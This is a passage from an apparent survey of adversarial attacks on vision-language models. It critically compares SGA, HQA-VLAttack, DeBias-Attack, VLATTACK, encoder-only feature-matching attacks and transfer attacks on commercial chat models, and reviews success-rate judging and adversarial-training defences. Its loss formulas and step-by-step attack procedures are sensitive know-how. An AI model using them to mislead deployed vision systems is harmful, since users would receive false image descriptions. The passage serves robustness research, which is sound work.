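The paper proposes the Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) as a remedy. It describes the altered pictures as "prone to approaching" the other captions when the attack is transferred to a new model. The percentages don't show that the pictures get closer to those captions. A perturbation that had no effect on TCL would also produce matches, because the picture would still be near all five captions. Telling the two apart would require comparing each picture's distance from the other captions before and after the attack.

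Among pictures that no longer match their original caption on ALBEF after Co-Attack, 40.51% don't match it on TCL either, but Co-Attack's overall success rate on TCL is only 15.21%. Having several correct captions makes the attacker's task harder. Without a comparison with unaltered pictures, though, we can't tell how much of the 40.51% the attack caused.

### SGA in three steps

The attacker first changes one word in each of the image's captions, choosing the substitute that makes the caption's vector least similar to the original image's vector.

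The attacker then keeps these altered captions fixed and uses PGD to find an image that is far from all of them. If $x_{t,k}'$ is the k-th altered caption and $g(x_i', s)$ is the altered image resized by a factor s, the attacker minimizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{M} \sum_{s \in S} \cos\left(E_t(x_{t,k}'),\; E_i(g(x_i', s))\right)$$

The resizing factors range from 0.5 to 1.5. A perturbation that works at only one size probably depends on fine details of the surrogate model, so averaging over sizes favours changes that also affect other models.

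Finally, the attacker returns to the original caption and searches again for a one-word change, this time the one that makes the caption least similar to the altered image. The finished pair still differs from the original by one word and 2/255 per pixel value. The order of the steps matters little, since starting and ending with the image gives a success rate of 45.84% from ALBEF to TCL, compared with 45.42% for the standard order. Two further rounds raise the rate to 48.37% but take twice as much computation.

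When attacks are made on ALBEF and tested on TCL, SGA succeeds 45.42% of the time, compared with 15.21% for Co-Attack. SGA also raises the success rate from 23.60% to 33.38% on CLIP-ViT and from 25.12% to 34.93% on CLIP-CNN. However, Co-Attack is a weak baseline on the CLIP models. A text-only attack on ALBEF's encoder, which changes one word and leaves the image alone, reaches 29.33% on CLIP-ViT and 32.69% on CLIP-CNN. SGA beats it by only about four points on CLIP-ViT and two on CLIP-CNN.

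Lu and colleagues claim that SGA beats the existing attacks in every transfer setting, but there is at least one exception. When attacks built on ALBEF are transferred to CLIP-ViT and the task is to find an image that matches a caption, the independent joint attack succeeds in 45.23% of cases and SGA in 44.16%.

The gain on TCL also shrinks at looser cut-offs. At R@10, SGA succeeds in 16.48% of cases, so most pictures that fail at R@1 still have a correct caption among the top ten.

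SGA's image and text perturbations, crafted together on ALBEF, reinforce each other only when transferred to a related model. If their effects were independent, the joint success rate on TCL would be 31% (from separate rates of 21.18% and 12.64%), but the measured rate is 45.42%. On CLIP-ViT, the expected rate is 35% and the measured rate is 33.38%. The coordination between the two perturbations evidently carries over to TCL but not to CLIP.

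Lu and colleagues' ablations, all on attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL, show that extra captions account for only part of SGA's advantage over Co-Attack. SGA's success rate falls from 45.94% to 40.04% with one caption instead of five, and to 34.04% with only the original image size. The extra image sizes therefore help about twice as much as the extra captions, and even the one-caption version is far ahead of Co-Attack's 15.21%. Part of the remaining gap may come from what each attack targets. Co-Attack disturbs ALBEF's fused representation, while SGA disturbs the encoders' vectors, which both ALBEF and TCL use to draw up their shortlists.

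### Pulling the wrong captions closer

SGA lowers the similarity between a picture and its captions but ignores every other caption in the pool. The problem, according to *HQA-VLAttack*, is that the similarity to wrong captions falls as well. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to a correct caption and 0.28 to a wrong one. If the attack lowers both by 0.10, the correct caption still ranks first. If it instead lowers the correct caption's similarity by 0.05 and raises the wrong one's by 0.05, the wrong caption ranks first, with 0.33 against 0.25.

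The proposed attack therefore adds the similarity to wrong captions to the objective. In simplified form, the attacker maximizes

$$\sum_{\text{wrong}} \cos\left(E_t(x_t'), E_i(x_i')\right) - 10 \sum_{\text{correct}} \cos\left(E_t(x_t'), E_i(x_i')\right)$$

The wrong captions come from other pictures in the same batch of 16. Zheng and colleagues' Feature Guidance Attack relies on the same principle.

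Before this step, the attacker pushes the image's features away from their original values in every layer of the encoder. Each layer's weight depends on how closely its summary vector resembles the last layer's. Later layers get only moderately more weight, because concentrating on them would make the perturbation too specific to the surrogate.

The text search also differs from SGA's. Because BERT doesn't distinguish antonyms from synonyms, the attacker prefers substitutes from a set of word vectors that place synonyms close together, and uses BERT only for words missing from that set. The attacker compares every combination of position and substitute and keeps the caption least similar to the image. The limit is still one word, but the substitutes come from a different pool, so the text budgets are equal only in the number of words changed.

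With the same pixel budget as SGA, the success rate of attacks moved from ALBEF to TCL rises from 45.42% to 73.02%. On CLIP-ViT it rises from 33.38% to 52.15%, well above the plain text attack for the first time. Attacks from CLIP on the fused models remain much harder. From CLIP-ViT, the method reaches 74.07% on CLIP-CNN but only 25.13% on ALBEF and 24.66% on TCL.

The image-only and text-only attacks in the tables are PGD and BERT-Attack, not the new method with one half removed, and their figures are almost the same as those Lu and colleagues reported. The gap between the new method's 52.15% and PGD's 8.96% is therefore weak evidence of how much the altered text contributes.

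### Removing what is specific to the surrogate

Yu and colleagues try to find and remove the part of the gradient that reflects the surrogate. They noticed that a perturbation computed on an image with almost no content, such as the average of all pictures in a dataset, can still fool the surrogate when added to a real photograph. Because the image contributes so little, they take such a perturbation to reflect the surrogate's own tendencies. In their tests, perturbations of this kind made on CLIP-ViT weakened more than ordinary ones when transferred to ALBEF and TCL, but worked comparatively well on CLIP-CNN.

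Their method, DeBias-Attack, computes two perturbations side by side, one on the real picture and one on the average image with a little fresh noise at each step. It yields a main gradient $g_m$ and a reference gradient $g_r$. The attacker corrects the main gradient as follows:

$$g_m - \beta\, \frac{\max\left(\langle g_m, g_r\rangle, 0\right)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

This subtracts most of the part of the main gradient that points the same way as the reference. If the two don't point the same way, the main gradient doesn't change. Suppose the main gradient points 4 units to the right and 3 up, and the reference points 2 units to the right. With β = 0.9, the attacker removes 3.6 of the 4 units to the right, which leaves 0.4 to the right and 3 up. Huang and colleagues used a similar projection for the opposite purpose, to remove the part of a gradient that conflicted with another one.

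The final image update combines the corrected direction with the ordinary gradient, so the correction reduces the surrogate's influence but does not eliminate it. After each image step, the attacker replaces one word in the caption to lower the caption's similarity to both the original image and the latest altered one.

On MSCOCO, when the models search for a caption, attacks crafted on ALBEF succeed in 95.21% of cases on TCL, 83.90% on CLIP-ViT and 82.35% on CLIP-CNN. When the models search for an image, the rates are 94.90%, 86.33% and 86.12%. But the pixel budget is 8/255, four times that of Lu and colleagues. The table below compares Flickr30K results for the two budgets.

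| Attack computed on ALBEF | Pixel budget | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (BERT-Attack) | none | 12.64 | 29.33 | 32.69 |
| Image only (PGD) | 2/255 | 3.06 | 8.96 | 10.34 |
| Co-Attack | 2/255 | 15.21 | 23.60 | 25.12 |
| SGA | 2/255 | 45.42 | 33.38 | 34.93 |
| HQA-VLAttack | 2/255 | 73.02 | 52.15 | 59.64 |
| Image only (PGD) | 8/255 | 24.47 | 10.95 | 14.32 |
| Co-Attack | 8/255 | 39.88 | 30.03 | 31.70 |
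| SGA | 8/255 | 87.42 | 37.05 | 39.91 |
| DeBias-Attack | 8/255 | 97.68 | 70.06 | 70.88 |

The larger budget nearly doubles SGA's rate on TCL but adds only four or five points on CLIP. More pixel change helps mainly when the surrogate and victim are similar. Most of DeBias-Attack's lead over the original SGA on TCL therefore comes from the budget, while on CLIP most of it comes from newer methods. HQA-VLAttack's results support this, since it beats SGA on both versions of CLIP with a quarter of SGA's larger budget. The table doesn't show whether HQA-VLAttack or DeBias-Attack is stronger, because neither paper tests both under the same conditions.

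Yu and colleagues tested their idea most directly by varying the strength of the correction, β. When β increased from 0 (no correction) to 0.9, the success rate of attacks transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT rose from 56.93% to 70.06%, but the rate on TCL fell slightly, from 93.26% to 91.89%. This makes sense if the correction removes directions that ALBEF shares with TCL, a close relative, but not with CLIP.

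In this search direction, DeBias-Attack's lead on CLIP-ViT depends on setting β to almost exactly 0.9. Its success rate is 66.47% at β = 0.8 and 63.93% at β = 1.0, both below the 66.92% reached by GLEAM, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison. Yu and colleagues report the effect of β on the same models that they use as victims, but an attacker under their threat model gets no feedback from the victim and so couldn't know which value would work best.

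Some figures also conflict. The main results give a success rate of 97.68% from ALBEF to TCL, but the ablations give 91.89% for what appears to be the same configuration, even though the two sets of results match for both versions of CLIP. In the MSCOCO results, Co-Attack computed on TCL succeeds 32.91% of the time on CLIP-ViT, far below the 51.37% for the text attack alone. That whole row is nearly identical to the corresponding Flickr30K row, which suggests a copying error.

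### A test of the image alone

Testing the same altered pictures on a captioning model isolates image transfer better, because the model receives only the picture. Lu and colleagues computed attacks on ALBEF for retrieval and gave the images to BLIP, a captioning model. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions.

With a budget of 2/255, Co-Attack lowered BLIP's score from 133.3 to 125.5, SGA lowered it to 116.0, and HQA-VLAttack lowered it to 104.6. In Yu and colleagues' captioning test, which started from the same score, SGA lowered it to 91.2 with a budget of 8/255, and DeBias-Attack lowered it to 56.3.

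The image part of these attacks therefore transfers, and it has improved considerably. A CIDEr score can't be converted into a success rate, because a caption can lose points for being less detailed without being wrong. But the results suggest that text's advantage in the earlier transfer tests was partly due to weak image attacks.

### From a pre-trained model to its fine-tuned versions

Developers often fine-tune a public pre-trained model, which means training it further for a particular task. An attacker may then have the original weights but not the final ones. *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) studied this situation. Fine-tuning had updated all the weights of the attacked models, but each kept most or all of the original model's structure.

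Their attack has three stages, and it stops as soon as the victim gives a wrong answer:

1. The attacker alters the image on the pre-trained model to make its features as different as possible from the original ones, in every block of the image encoder and of the transformer that combines image and text. This objective needs no task labels, so it works even if the fine-tuned model has a different output layer.
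2. If the victim still answers correctly, the attacker restores the original image and tries one-word substitutions from BERT-Attack, querying the victim after each. The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.95 to the original.
3. If every substitution fails, the attacker returns to the altered image and pairs it with the failed texts, starting with those closest in meaning to the original. For each text, the attacker improves the image for a few more steps and queries the victim again.

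The pixel budget is 16/255, or 4/255 when the task is to locate an object. The image perturbation always comes from the pre-trained model, but the text search and the decision to stop both use the victim model's answers, so this isn't a pure transfer test.

The joint stage runs only after the image and text attacks have both failed, so the total success rate includes every case in which changing one input was enough. Yin and colleagues report the total and the rates for the image and text attacks run separately. The last column gives the range these figures allow for the share that the joint stage adds. The share is smallest, at the total minus both separate rates, if the image and text attacks never succeed on the same case. It is largest, at the total minus the higher of the two rates, if the weaker attack succeeds only where the stronger one does.

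| Model and task | Image only | Text only | VLATTACK total | Possible share of the joint stage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, VQAv2 | 65.20 | 17.24 | 78.05 | 0 to 12.9 |
| ViLT, NLVR2 | 52.17 | 32.18 | 66.65 | 0 to 14.5 |
| BLIP, VQAv2 | 25.04 | 21.04 | 48.78 | 2.7 to 23.7 |
| BLIP, NLVR2 | 27.16 | 33.08 | 52.66 | 0 to 19.6 |
| UniTAB, VQAv2 | 48.40 | 14.20 | 62.20 | 0 to 13.8 |
| UniTAB, RefCOCO | 89.70 | 13.68 | 93.52 | 0 to 3.8 |
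| OFA, VQAv2 | 54.05 | 10.22 | 78.82 | 14.6 to 24.8 |
| OFA, SNLI-VE | 29.19 | 10.51 | 41.78 | 2.1 to 12.6 |

(NLVR2 tests whether a statement is true of a pair of photographs, and RefCOCO asks the model to locate an object. UniTAB and OFA are models that write their answers as a sequence of tokens.)

The joint stage must account for at least 14.6 points for OFA on VQAv2. For ViLT, the image and text attacks could explain the entire total. The upper limits may be somewhat too low, since the separate image attack probably ran for 40 steps, while the first stage allows only 20. Some of the joint stage's successes may also come from the extra image steps or from repeated attempts, rather than from any interaction between image and text. Yin and colleagues tested a version that pairs the finished image with each text without improving the image further. It did worse than the full method, which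 suggests that the additional image steps help.

The image attack beats the text attack in seven of these eight rows, unlike in most of Lu and colleagues' transfer tests. Here the victim is derived directly from the surrogate, and the pixel budget for most tasks is eight times as large, so the image perturbation is more likely to work on the victim. The text must also stay very close to the original. The text attack's advantage in Lu and colleagues' tests is therefore a result of less closely related models and small pixel budgets, not a general property of transfer attacks.

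Yin and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to judge 650 answers that ViLT gave to VQAv2 questions after the attack. The workers saw the original image and question with the new answer. They called 287 answers (44%) definitely wrong and 307 (47%) definitely correct. The automatic success rate for this model and task is 78.05%. The automatic test accepts only the most common reference answer, so it can count a reasonable alternative as a successful attack. Yin and colleagues use the study to confirm that their method beats an image-only baseline, for which the workers called 179 answers definitely wrong. The study also suggests that the automatic rate considerably overstates how often the attack causes a real mistake.

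Ramesh Babu and colleagues' coordinated attack on question answering needs neither the victim's weights nor those of the model it was built from. Changed words may also explain much of Guan and colleagues' success in transferring attacks from ViLT to VisualBERT. Their attack could replace three words per question, and Lu and colleagues' word substitutions worked almost equally well whichever model was used to choose them.

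## Image attacks on the encoders of chat models, including commercial ones

Chat models such as GPT-4o generate free-form replies, unlike retrieval models and many question-answering models. Their developers often keep the weights secret, but an attacker may still be able to attack the models through a public image encoder.

### How a picture becomes a description

A chat model that accepts pictures usually consists of an image encoder, a projection layer and a language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses LLaVA as its example. In LLaVA, CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and the projection layer converts them into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model processes these with the user's question and writes the reply one token at a time. LLaVA's developers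 trained the projection layer and the language model but left the encoder unchanged, so anyone who has CLIP's public weights also has LLaVA's encoder.

The language model receives the encoder's feature vectors rather than the pixels, so it could not tell apart two pictures that produced identical vectors. An attacker can therefore alter a photograph of a tank until its features resemble those of an ambulance, and expect the model to describe an ambulance. The match is never perfect, so the reply may still mention the tank or mix the two objects. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's question, because the encoder processes the picture without it.

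### Attacking only the encoder

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested this idea on four open models. For a targeted attack, they alter the source picture to minimize

$$\mathrm{MSE}\left(E_i(x_i'),\; E_i(x_{target})\right)$$

the mean squared difference between its features and those of a target picture. For an untargeted attack, they maximize the difference from the source picture's own features instead.

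The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters of these models, so computing gradients through it alone takes little compute. On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder attack took about 100 seconds per picture, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. In earlier experiments on entailment, attacks that targeted the answer worked better than attacks that targeted features, but the longer path through a chat model may make answer attacks harder to optimize. Zini and colleagues give no success rate for the full-model attack, so it can't be properly compared with the encoder attack.

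The attacks used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each paired at random with another photograph as its target, and ran for 50 steps. Each model then described the altered picture in one sentence, and a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged the result. The table gives success rates averaged over four runs, with standard deviations of at most 2.4 points. The paper's budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, correspond to about 13/255, 26/255 and 51/255.

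| Model | Targeted, 13/255 | Targeted, 26/255 | Targeted, 51/255 | Untargeted, 13/255 | Untargeted, 26/255 | Untargeted, 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.15 | 47.12 | 45.91 | 99.79 | 99.78 | 99.77 |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2 | 20.9 | 25.0 | 93.7 | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 97.1 |

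Even the smallest budget here is larger than the 8/255 that most of the retrieval and question-answering studies use. The largest allows each colour value to change by a fifth of its full range, which a viewer would probably notice. The paper has no control using random noise of the same size, so some of the untargeted successes at the largest budget may come from ordinary damage to the picture.

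The targeted rate on Phi-3.5-Vision may be no better than chance. More than a tenth of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so over 1% of random pairs should show two dogs. The judge counts two descriptions as matching if they share a main idea, object or action, so it might match two dog images even without an attack.

Zini and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture explain the spread between models, but they don't test this. Their figures rule out some simple explanations. The untargeted attack succeeds at least 93% of the time on Phi, so Phi's features aren't hard to move. Encoder size doesn't explain the spread either, since Phi's encoder has 424 million parameters and Granite's has 442 million. A fourfold increase in the pixel budget doesn't help on Phi, so the budget isn't what limits the attack.

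The attack may suit some models better than others. Some expose features from intermediate layers and others only the final ones, so Zini and colleagues had to adapt the attack to each model. If the features they matched on Phi aren't the ones that most affect its language model, the description could still differ from what the attacker wanted, even after a close match. Alternatively, 50 steps may have been too few to reach the target features. Reporting how close the features came to the target would help distinguish these explanations.

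### Transfer to commercial models

To attack a commercial model, researchers compute the perturbation on public encoders and upload the altered picture. *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several such attacks on 100 photographs, using a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each attack tries to make the model describe a chosen target picture. The table leaves out Qwen3-VL-8B, which is also listed as commercial in the paper although its weights are public.

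| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, two CLIP encoders | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| M-Attack, smaller CLIP encoder | 43 | 50 | 26 | 25 | 21 |
| M-Attack, larger CLIP encoder | 65 | 66 | 34 | 53 | 42 |
| M-Attack, both encoders | 86 | 89 | 63 | 77 | 69 |
| AnyAttack, best version | 60 | 59 | 53 | 44 | 46 |
| DarkLLM, larger version | 67.7 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 | 60.6 |

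(The results name Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the paper's description of the experiment names Gemini 2.0 Flash.)

M-Attack, an established method, succeeds in 34% to 66% of cases when the attacker uses only the larger encoder, and in 63% to 89% when the attacker uses both. A perturbation that works on two encoders is less likely to depend on the quirks of either. The choice of method matters even more than the number of encoders. AttackVLM almost never succeeds, even though it uses the same two encoders and pixel budget as the strongest version of M-Attack.

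AttackVLM matches the features of whole pictures, whereas M-Attack repeatedly samples local regions and matches their features. The target's content must therefore appear in many different crops of the altered picture, which probably discourages patterns that work only for one encoder at one exact position. Lu and colleagues similarly improved transfer by averaging their attack over several image sizes.

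Sun and colleagues' own method, DarkLLM, trains a language model to turn a written instruction into a perturbation. The perturbation generator doesn't receive the photograph, so the attacker can use the same perturbation on any picture instead of optimizing one for each. On all five models, DarkLLM does better than AnyAttack, which also avoids optimizing for each picture, but worse than M-Attack with both encoders.

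Huang and colleagues report a higher success rate still, 96% on GPT-4o. M-Attack, which is equivalent to the version of their attack guided only by the target drawing, scores 82%. On Gemini 2.0, their attack scores 86% and M-Attack 80%. Their attack reaches 90% on LLaVA-13B and 82% on BLIP-2, both open models, so the commercial models as a group weren't harder to mislead than the open ones.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the Li behind ALBEF or BERT-Attack) used more varied surrogates in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. Their method, MPCAttack, combines three encoders trained in different ways: CLIP, the encoder of a small chat model called InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures without text. The chat model also writes descriptions of the source and target pictures. CLIP encodes these descriptions, and the attacker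 mixes the resulting text vectors with CLIP's image vectors, using weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

The attacker joins the features from the three encoders into one long vector and minimizes

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp\left(s_t/(\omega\tau)\right)}{\exp(s_t/\tau) + \exp(s_s/\tau)}$$

where $s_t$ is the altered picture's similarity to the target and $s_s$ its similarity to the source. With ω = 1, lowering this loss pulls the picture towards the target and away from the source. The paper sets ω to 2. With that value, the formula as printed would push the picture away from the target as soon as it resembled the target more than the source. The high targeted rates suggest that the actual code works differently.

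These are MPCAttack's success rates with a budget of 16/255:

| Model | ImageNet, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | Flickr30K, targeted | Flickr30K, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 98.7 | 23.22 | 61.84 |
| GPT-5 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 24.78 | 54.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 12.90 | 38.00 |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.2 | 66.7 | 15.46 | 65.22 |

On ImageNet, M-Attack scores lower on every model in both kinds of attack, with targeted rates of 57.6% on GPT-4o and 67.6% on GPT-5. When Li and colleagues removed one kind of encoder at a time, removing CLIP weakened the attack most. They attribute this to how closely CLIP's features relate to those of the encoders in chat models. Claude 3.5 might resist targeted attacks on ImageNet so well because its encoder is less like CLIP, but Anthropic hasn't published the details needed to check.

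OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 in 2024, and Google released Gemini 3 Flash, the newest commercial model in these tests, in December 2025. All three companies have since replaced these models, so the success rates apply to an earlier generation.

The results don't show a clear trend towards more robust models. MPCAttack succeeds more often on GPT-5 than on the older GPT-4o, while M-Attack succeeds less often on GPT-5-mini than on GPT-4o. The eight-point difference between M-Attack's best rates on the two Gemini models could be chance, because the test used only 100 pictures. Chen and Ghadiyaram found low success rates on the later Gemini 3.7 Flash, but their attacks added speech and on-screen text, so the results don't show how that model would respond to altered features.

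### When a description counts as a success

The simplest way to judge a free-text reply is to search it for keywords from the target description. Like exact comparison, this can miss a reply that describes the target in different words. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the target is a cart loaded with luggage, and a search for "luggage" and "cart" would not match a reply about a trolley full of suitcases.

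A second method converts the reply and the target caption into vectors and measures their similarity. This can capture the similarity between "trolley" and "cart", but it produces a score rather than a yes or no.

Most of these studies use a language model as the judge to measure success rates. Sun and colleagues ask the judge to score similarity from 0 to 1 and count anything above 0.3 as a success. In their instructions, a score from 0.3 to 0.5 means the same general theme but different descriptions, so an attack can succeed without making the attacked model name the right object. Huang and colleagues also use 0.3, while Li and colleagues require more than 0.5.

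M-Attack's results on GPT-4o show how much these choices can matter:

| Study and pictures | Reference for the target | Threshold | Average similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, 100 photographs | GPT-4o's description of the target | 0.3 | 0.47 | 86% |
| Huang | target caption | 0.3 | not given | 82% |
| Li, ImageNet | GPT-4o's description of the target | 0.5 | 0.48 | 57.6% |
| Li, Flickr30K | human captions | 0.5 | 0.17 | 9.72% |

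The first and third rows have almost the same average similarity, but their success rates differ by 28 points. The two studies use somewhat different encoders and pictures, but most of this gap probably comes from the threshold.

The stricter threshold of 0.5 would also change the ranking of methods in Sun and colleagues' comparison. For GPT-4o, AnyAttack exceeds 0.3 on 60% of the pictures, but its average similarity is only 0.22. If a quarter of all replies exceeded 0.5, the average would be at least 0.23, so fewer than a quarter did. DarkLLM has a success rate of 67.7%, but its average similarity is 0.28, which is below the 0.3 that a single reply needs to count as a success. By the same reasoning, its rate would fall to about 41% at most.

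The threshold doesn't fully explain the difference in success rates. Li and colleagues report that AnyAttack succeeds 0.8% of the time on GPT-4o, with an average similarity of 0.03. Sun and colleagues tested four versions of AnyAttack, and one that uses a different training loss succeeds 7% of the time, with an average similarity of 0.04. Li and colleagues may have tested a weaker version.

The difference in judging also explains only part of the drop between ImageNet and Flickr30K. On Flickr30K, the judge compares the model's reply with human captions instead of the model's own description. Li and colleagues suggest that a reply may not cover everything that five different captions mention, which lowers the similarity. This would explain the lower targeted rates. But an untargeted attack succeeds when the similarity to the original is low, so the same effect should raise the untargeted rates.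 Instead, MPCAttack's untargeted rate on GPT-4o fell from 98.7% to 61.84%.

Another possible reason is that the pictures in Flickr30K resemble each other more. Many show people doing everyday activities, so a wrong description may still partly match the right one. Even for CoA, an attack that rarely works, the average similarity to the target is higher on Flickr30K than on ImageNet (0.08 compared with 0.02 on GPT-4o).

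Untargeted success rates can include replies that would have counted as successes without an attack. CoA has an untargeted success rate of 5% to 7% on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 but 36.1% on Claude 3.5. Since CoA barely affects the other models, Claude's descriptions of the same picture may often differ enough to score below 0.5 even without an attack. MPCAttack's 66.7% on Claude would then overstate the attack's effect. The size of the overstatement could be estimated by having Claude describe each unaltered picture twice and comparing the two descriptions.

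Zini and colleagues' judge outputs only true or false, and its instructions favour the attacker in both experiments. Two descriptions match in the targeted experiment if they share a main idea, object or action, and they differ in the untargeted experiment if any one of these differs. A sleeping dog and a running dog could therefore count as a match in the targeted experiment and as a difference in the untargeted one.

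"Success rate" can have two meanings within one paper. For untargeted attacks on LLaVA's captions, Sun and colleagues define it as the relative drop in the CIDEr score. Their 19.3% rate on MSCOCO means that the score fell by 19.3%, not that 19.3% of the captions became wrong.

A reply that meets the threshold may also be a fair description of the altered picture. Given one of Huang and colleagues' M-Attack pictures, a model described a sailboat's mast with a faint, distorted cityscape laid over it. If people can also see those faint shapes at 16/255, the model has described the perturbation more than it has misread the picture. Human checks are useful because they can differ from automatic ones, as when Yin and colleagues' crowdworkers judged far fewer answers to be wrong than the automatic test did.

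### Changing the prompt as well

The attacks on commercial models above change only the image. Fang and colleagues also change the prompt, and they give the most direct comparison of single and joint attacks on a model that writes its own replies. The table shows their results for LLaVA on all four tasks, with images generated by DALL-E 3. The scores measure how similar the replies are to the target reply, "I am sorry".

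| What the attacker changes | Classification | Captioning | General questions | Specific questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.310 | 0.420 | 0.472 | 0.495 | 0.424 |
| Text only | 0.624 | 0.741 | 0.543 | 0.816 | 0.681 |
| Image only | 0.756 | 0.752 | 0.438 | 0.829 | 0.693 |
| Both, without joint optimization | 0.796 | 0.823 | 0.710 | 0.841 | 0.793 |
| Both, with joint optimization | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.854 | 0.903 | 0.872 |

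Changing both the image and the text raises the average by 0.10 over changing the image alone, and optimizing the two together adds another 0.08. Unaltered inputs already score 0.424, even though an ordinary caption is unrelated to an apology.

Other image attacks do better than the one in the image-only row, as they do on general questions alone. TA-UAP, a baseline that applies the same perturbation to every picture, averages 0.822, only 0.05 below the full method.

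The consistency of this lead is a reason for caution. On LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the joint attack scores exactly 0.050 more than TA-UAP for every task and dataset, 24 combinations in all. A second image-only baseline scores exactly 0.030 less than TA-UAP in all 24. Separate measurements would normally vary more. The paper also gives the pixel budget as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another. Other researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone could rely much on these results.

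Fang and colleagues also transferred their attack from LLaVA to commercial models and report success rates of 37.9% on GPT-4o, 41.3% on Gemini 2.0 and 49.6% on Claude 3.5. Claude was the most vulnerable of the three, but in Li and colleagues' targeted tests on ImageNet it was by far the most resistant. A user of a commercial service can't enter the attack's text perturbation, and the paper doesn't explain what text the commercial models received, so these rates are not clear evidence for a joint attack.

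### Encoders trained to resist

If the weakness lies in the image encoder, a more robust encoder should help. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the correct output anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta;\, x_i + \delta,\, p,\, y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the perturbation δ, within the budget, that most increases the loss L for the correct reply y to an image $x_i$ and prompt p. The outer part then adjusts the weights θ to lower that loss.

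Earlier defences such as FARE and Sim-CLIP apply adversarial training to CLIP's encoder alone and keep its features close to the original ones, so a developer can swap the new encoder into an existing chat model without retraining the rest. But staying close to CLIP limits how robust the encoder can become.

Malik and colleagues dropped the requirement that the encoder stay close to CLIP. They took encoders adversarially trained on very large collections of image-text pairs and trained LLaVA's projection layer and language model to work with them. Under strong attacks with full access to the model, this improved captions by an average of 28 CIDEr points and visual question answering accuracy by 11.7%, compared with encoders that stay close to CLIP. Adversarially training the resulting chat model added another 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3% in accuracy.

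The kind of training data mattered as well as the amount. To choose encoders, Malik and colleagues learned a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's and tested whether the mapped features could still classify attacked pictures. Encoders whose adversarial training included image-text pairs did well, while those trained adversarially only on ImageNet's labelled photographs were noticeably weaker.

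A chat model with an ordinary CLIP encoder did worse on both attacked and unaltered images after Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to it. This training adjusts the projection layer and the language model, which come after the encoder. If an attack has already made the features of a tank resemble those of an ambulance, these later parts have little information left from which to recover the tank.

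These improvements can't be converted into lower attack success rates. They were also measured using attacks that target the model's reply with full access to the model, so they don't measure protection against targeted feature matching or transfer from another encoder. Robust encoders should also help against these attacks, because they limit how far a small pixel change can move the features, but how much they help is an open question.

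Malik and colleagues also tested changes to the wording of the prompt and a defence for ordinary chat models that takes less compute. Applying strong random transformations to each picture before it reaches the encoder raised performance under attack from near zero to a level comparable with the robust models, with little loss on unaltered pictures. The attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations. An attacker who knew about them could optimize the perturbation over many random versions of the picture. M-Attack already does something similar with its random crops, so it may be harder to stop with this defence.

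## Measurements of how models respond to paraphrase

The text attacks described so far search for wording that makes a model fail, but ordinary users also reword questions without trying to cause a failure. A reliable model should give the same answer to "Is there a dog in the picture?" and "Does the picture show a dog?" Several studies keep the image fixed and measure the flip rate, which is how often rewording the question changes the answer. The rate includes changes from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong answer to another.

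The flip rate depends heavily on how researchers choose the paraphrases. Suppose each question has five paraphrases, each with an independent 10% chance of changing the model's answer. A researcher who picks one without consulting the model will see a flip 10% of the time, which estimates what ordinary users would encounter. A researcher who tries all five and keeps any that changes the answer will find one for 41% of questions, which is the success rate of an attack even if every paraphrase preserves the question's meaning.

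### An early test on question answering

Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*, present their paraphrases as an attack. They describe them as rewordings that fool the question-answering model while keeping the meaning. But their procedure never consults that model. A translation system turns each question into French and Portuguese and back into English, which produces several candidates. Each candidate $q'$ then receives a score for its closeness to the original question $q$:

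$$S(q, q') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(q' \mid q)}{P(q \mid q)}\right)$$

$P(q' \mid q)$ is the probability that the translation system turns $q$ into $q'$. Dividing by the probability of getting the original question back corrects for questions that are hard to reproduce. Tang and colleagues penalize candidates that contain unknown words or differ from the original by more than a set edit distance, then keep the candidate with the highest score. They call the resulting questions "model-agnostic", so the study measures the effect of ordinary rewording, even though its title uses the word "adversarial".

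The paraphrases changed 36.72% of the answers that BUTD, a standard model at the time, gave to VQAv2 questions. Accuracy fell much less, from 63.32% to 54.03%, because some changes corrected wrong answers or replaced one wrong answer with another.

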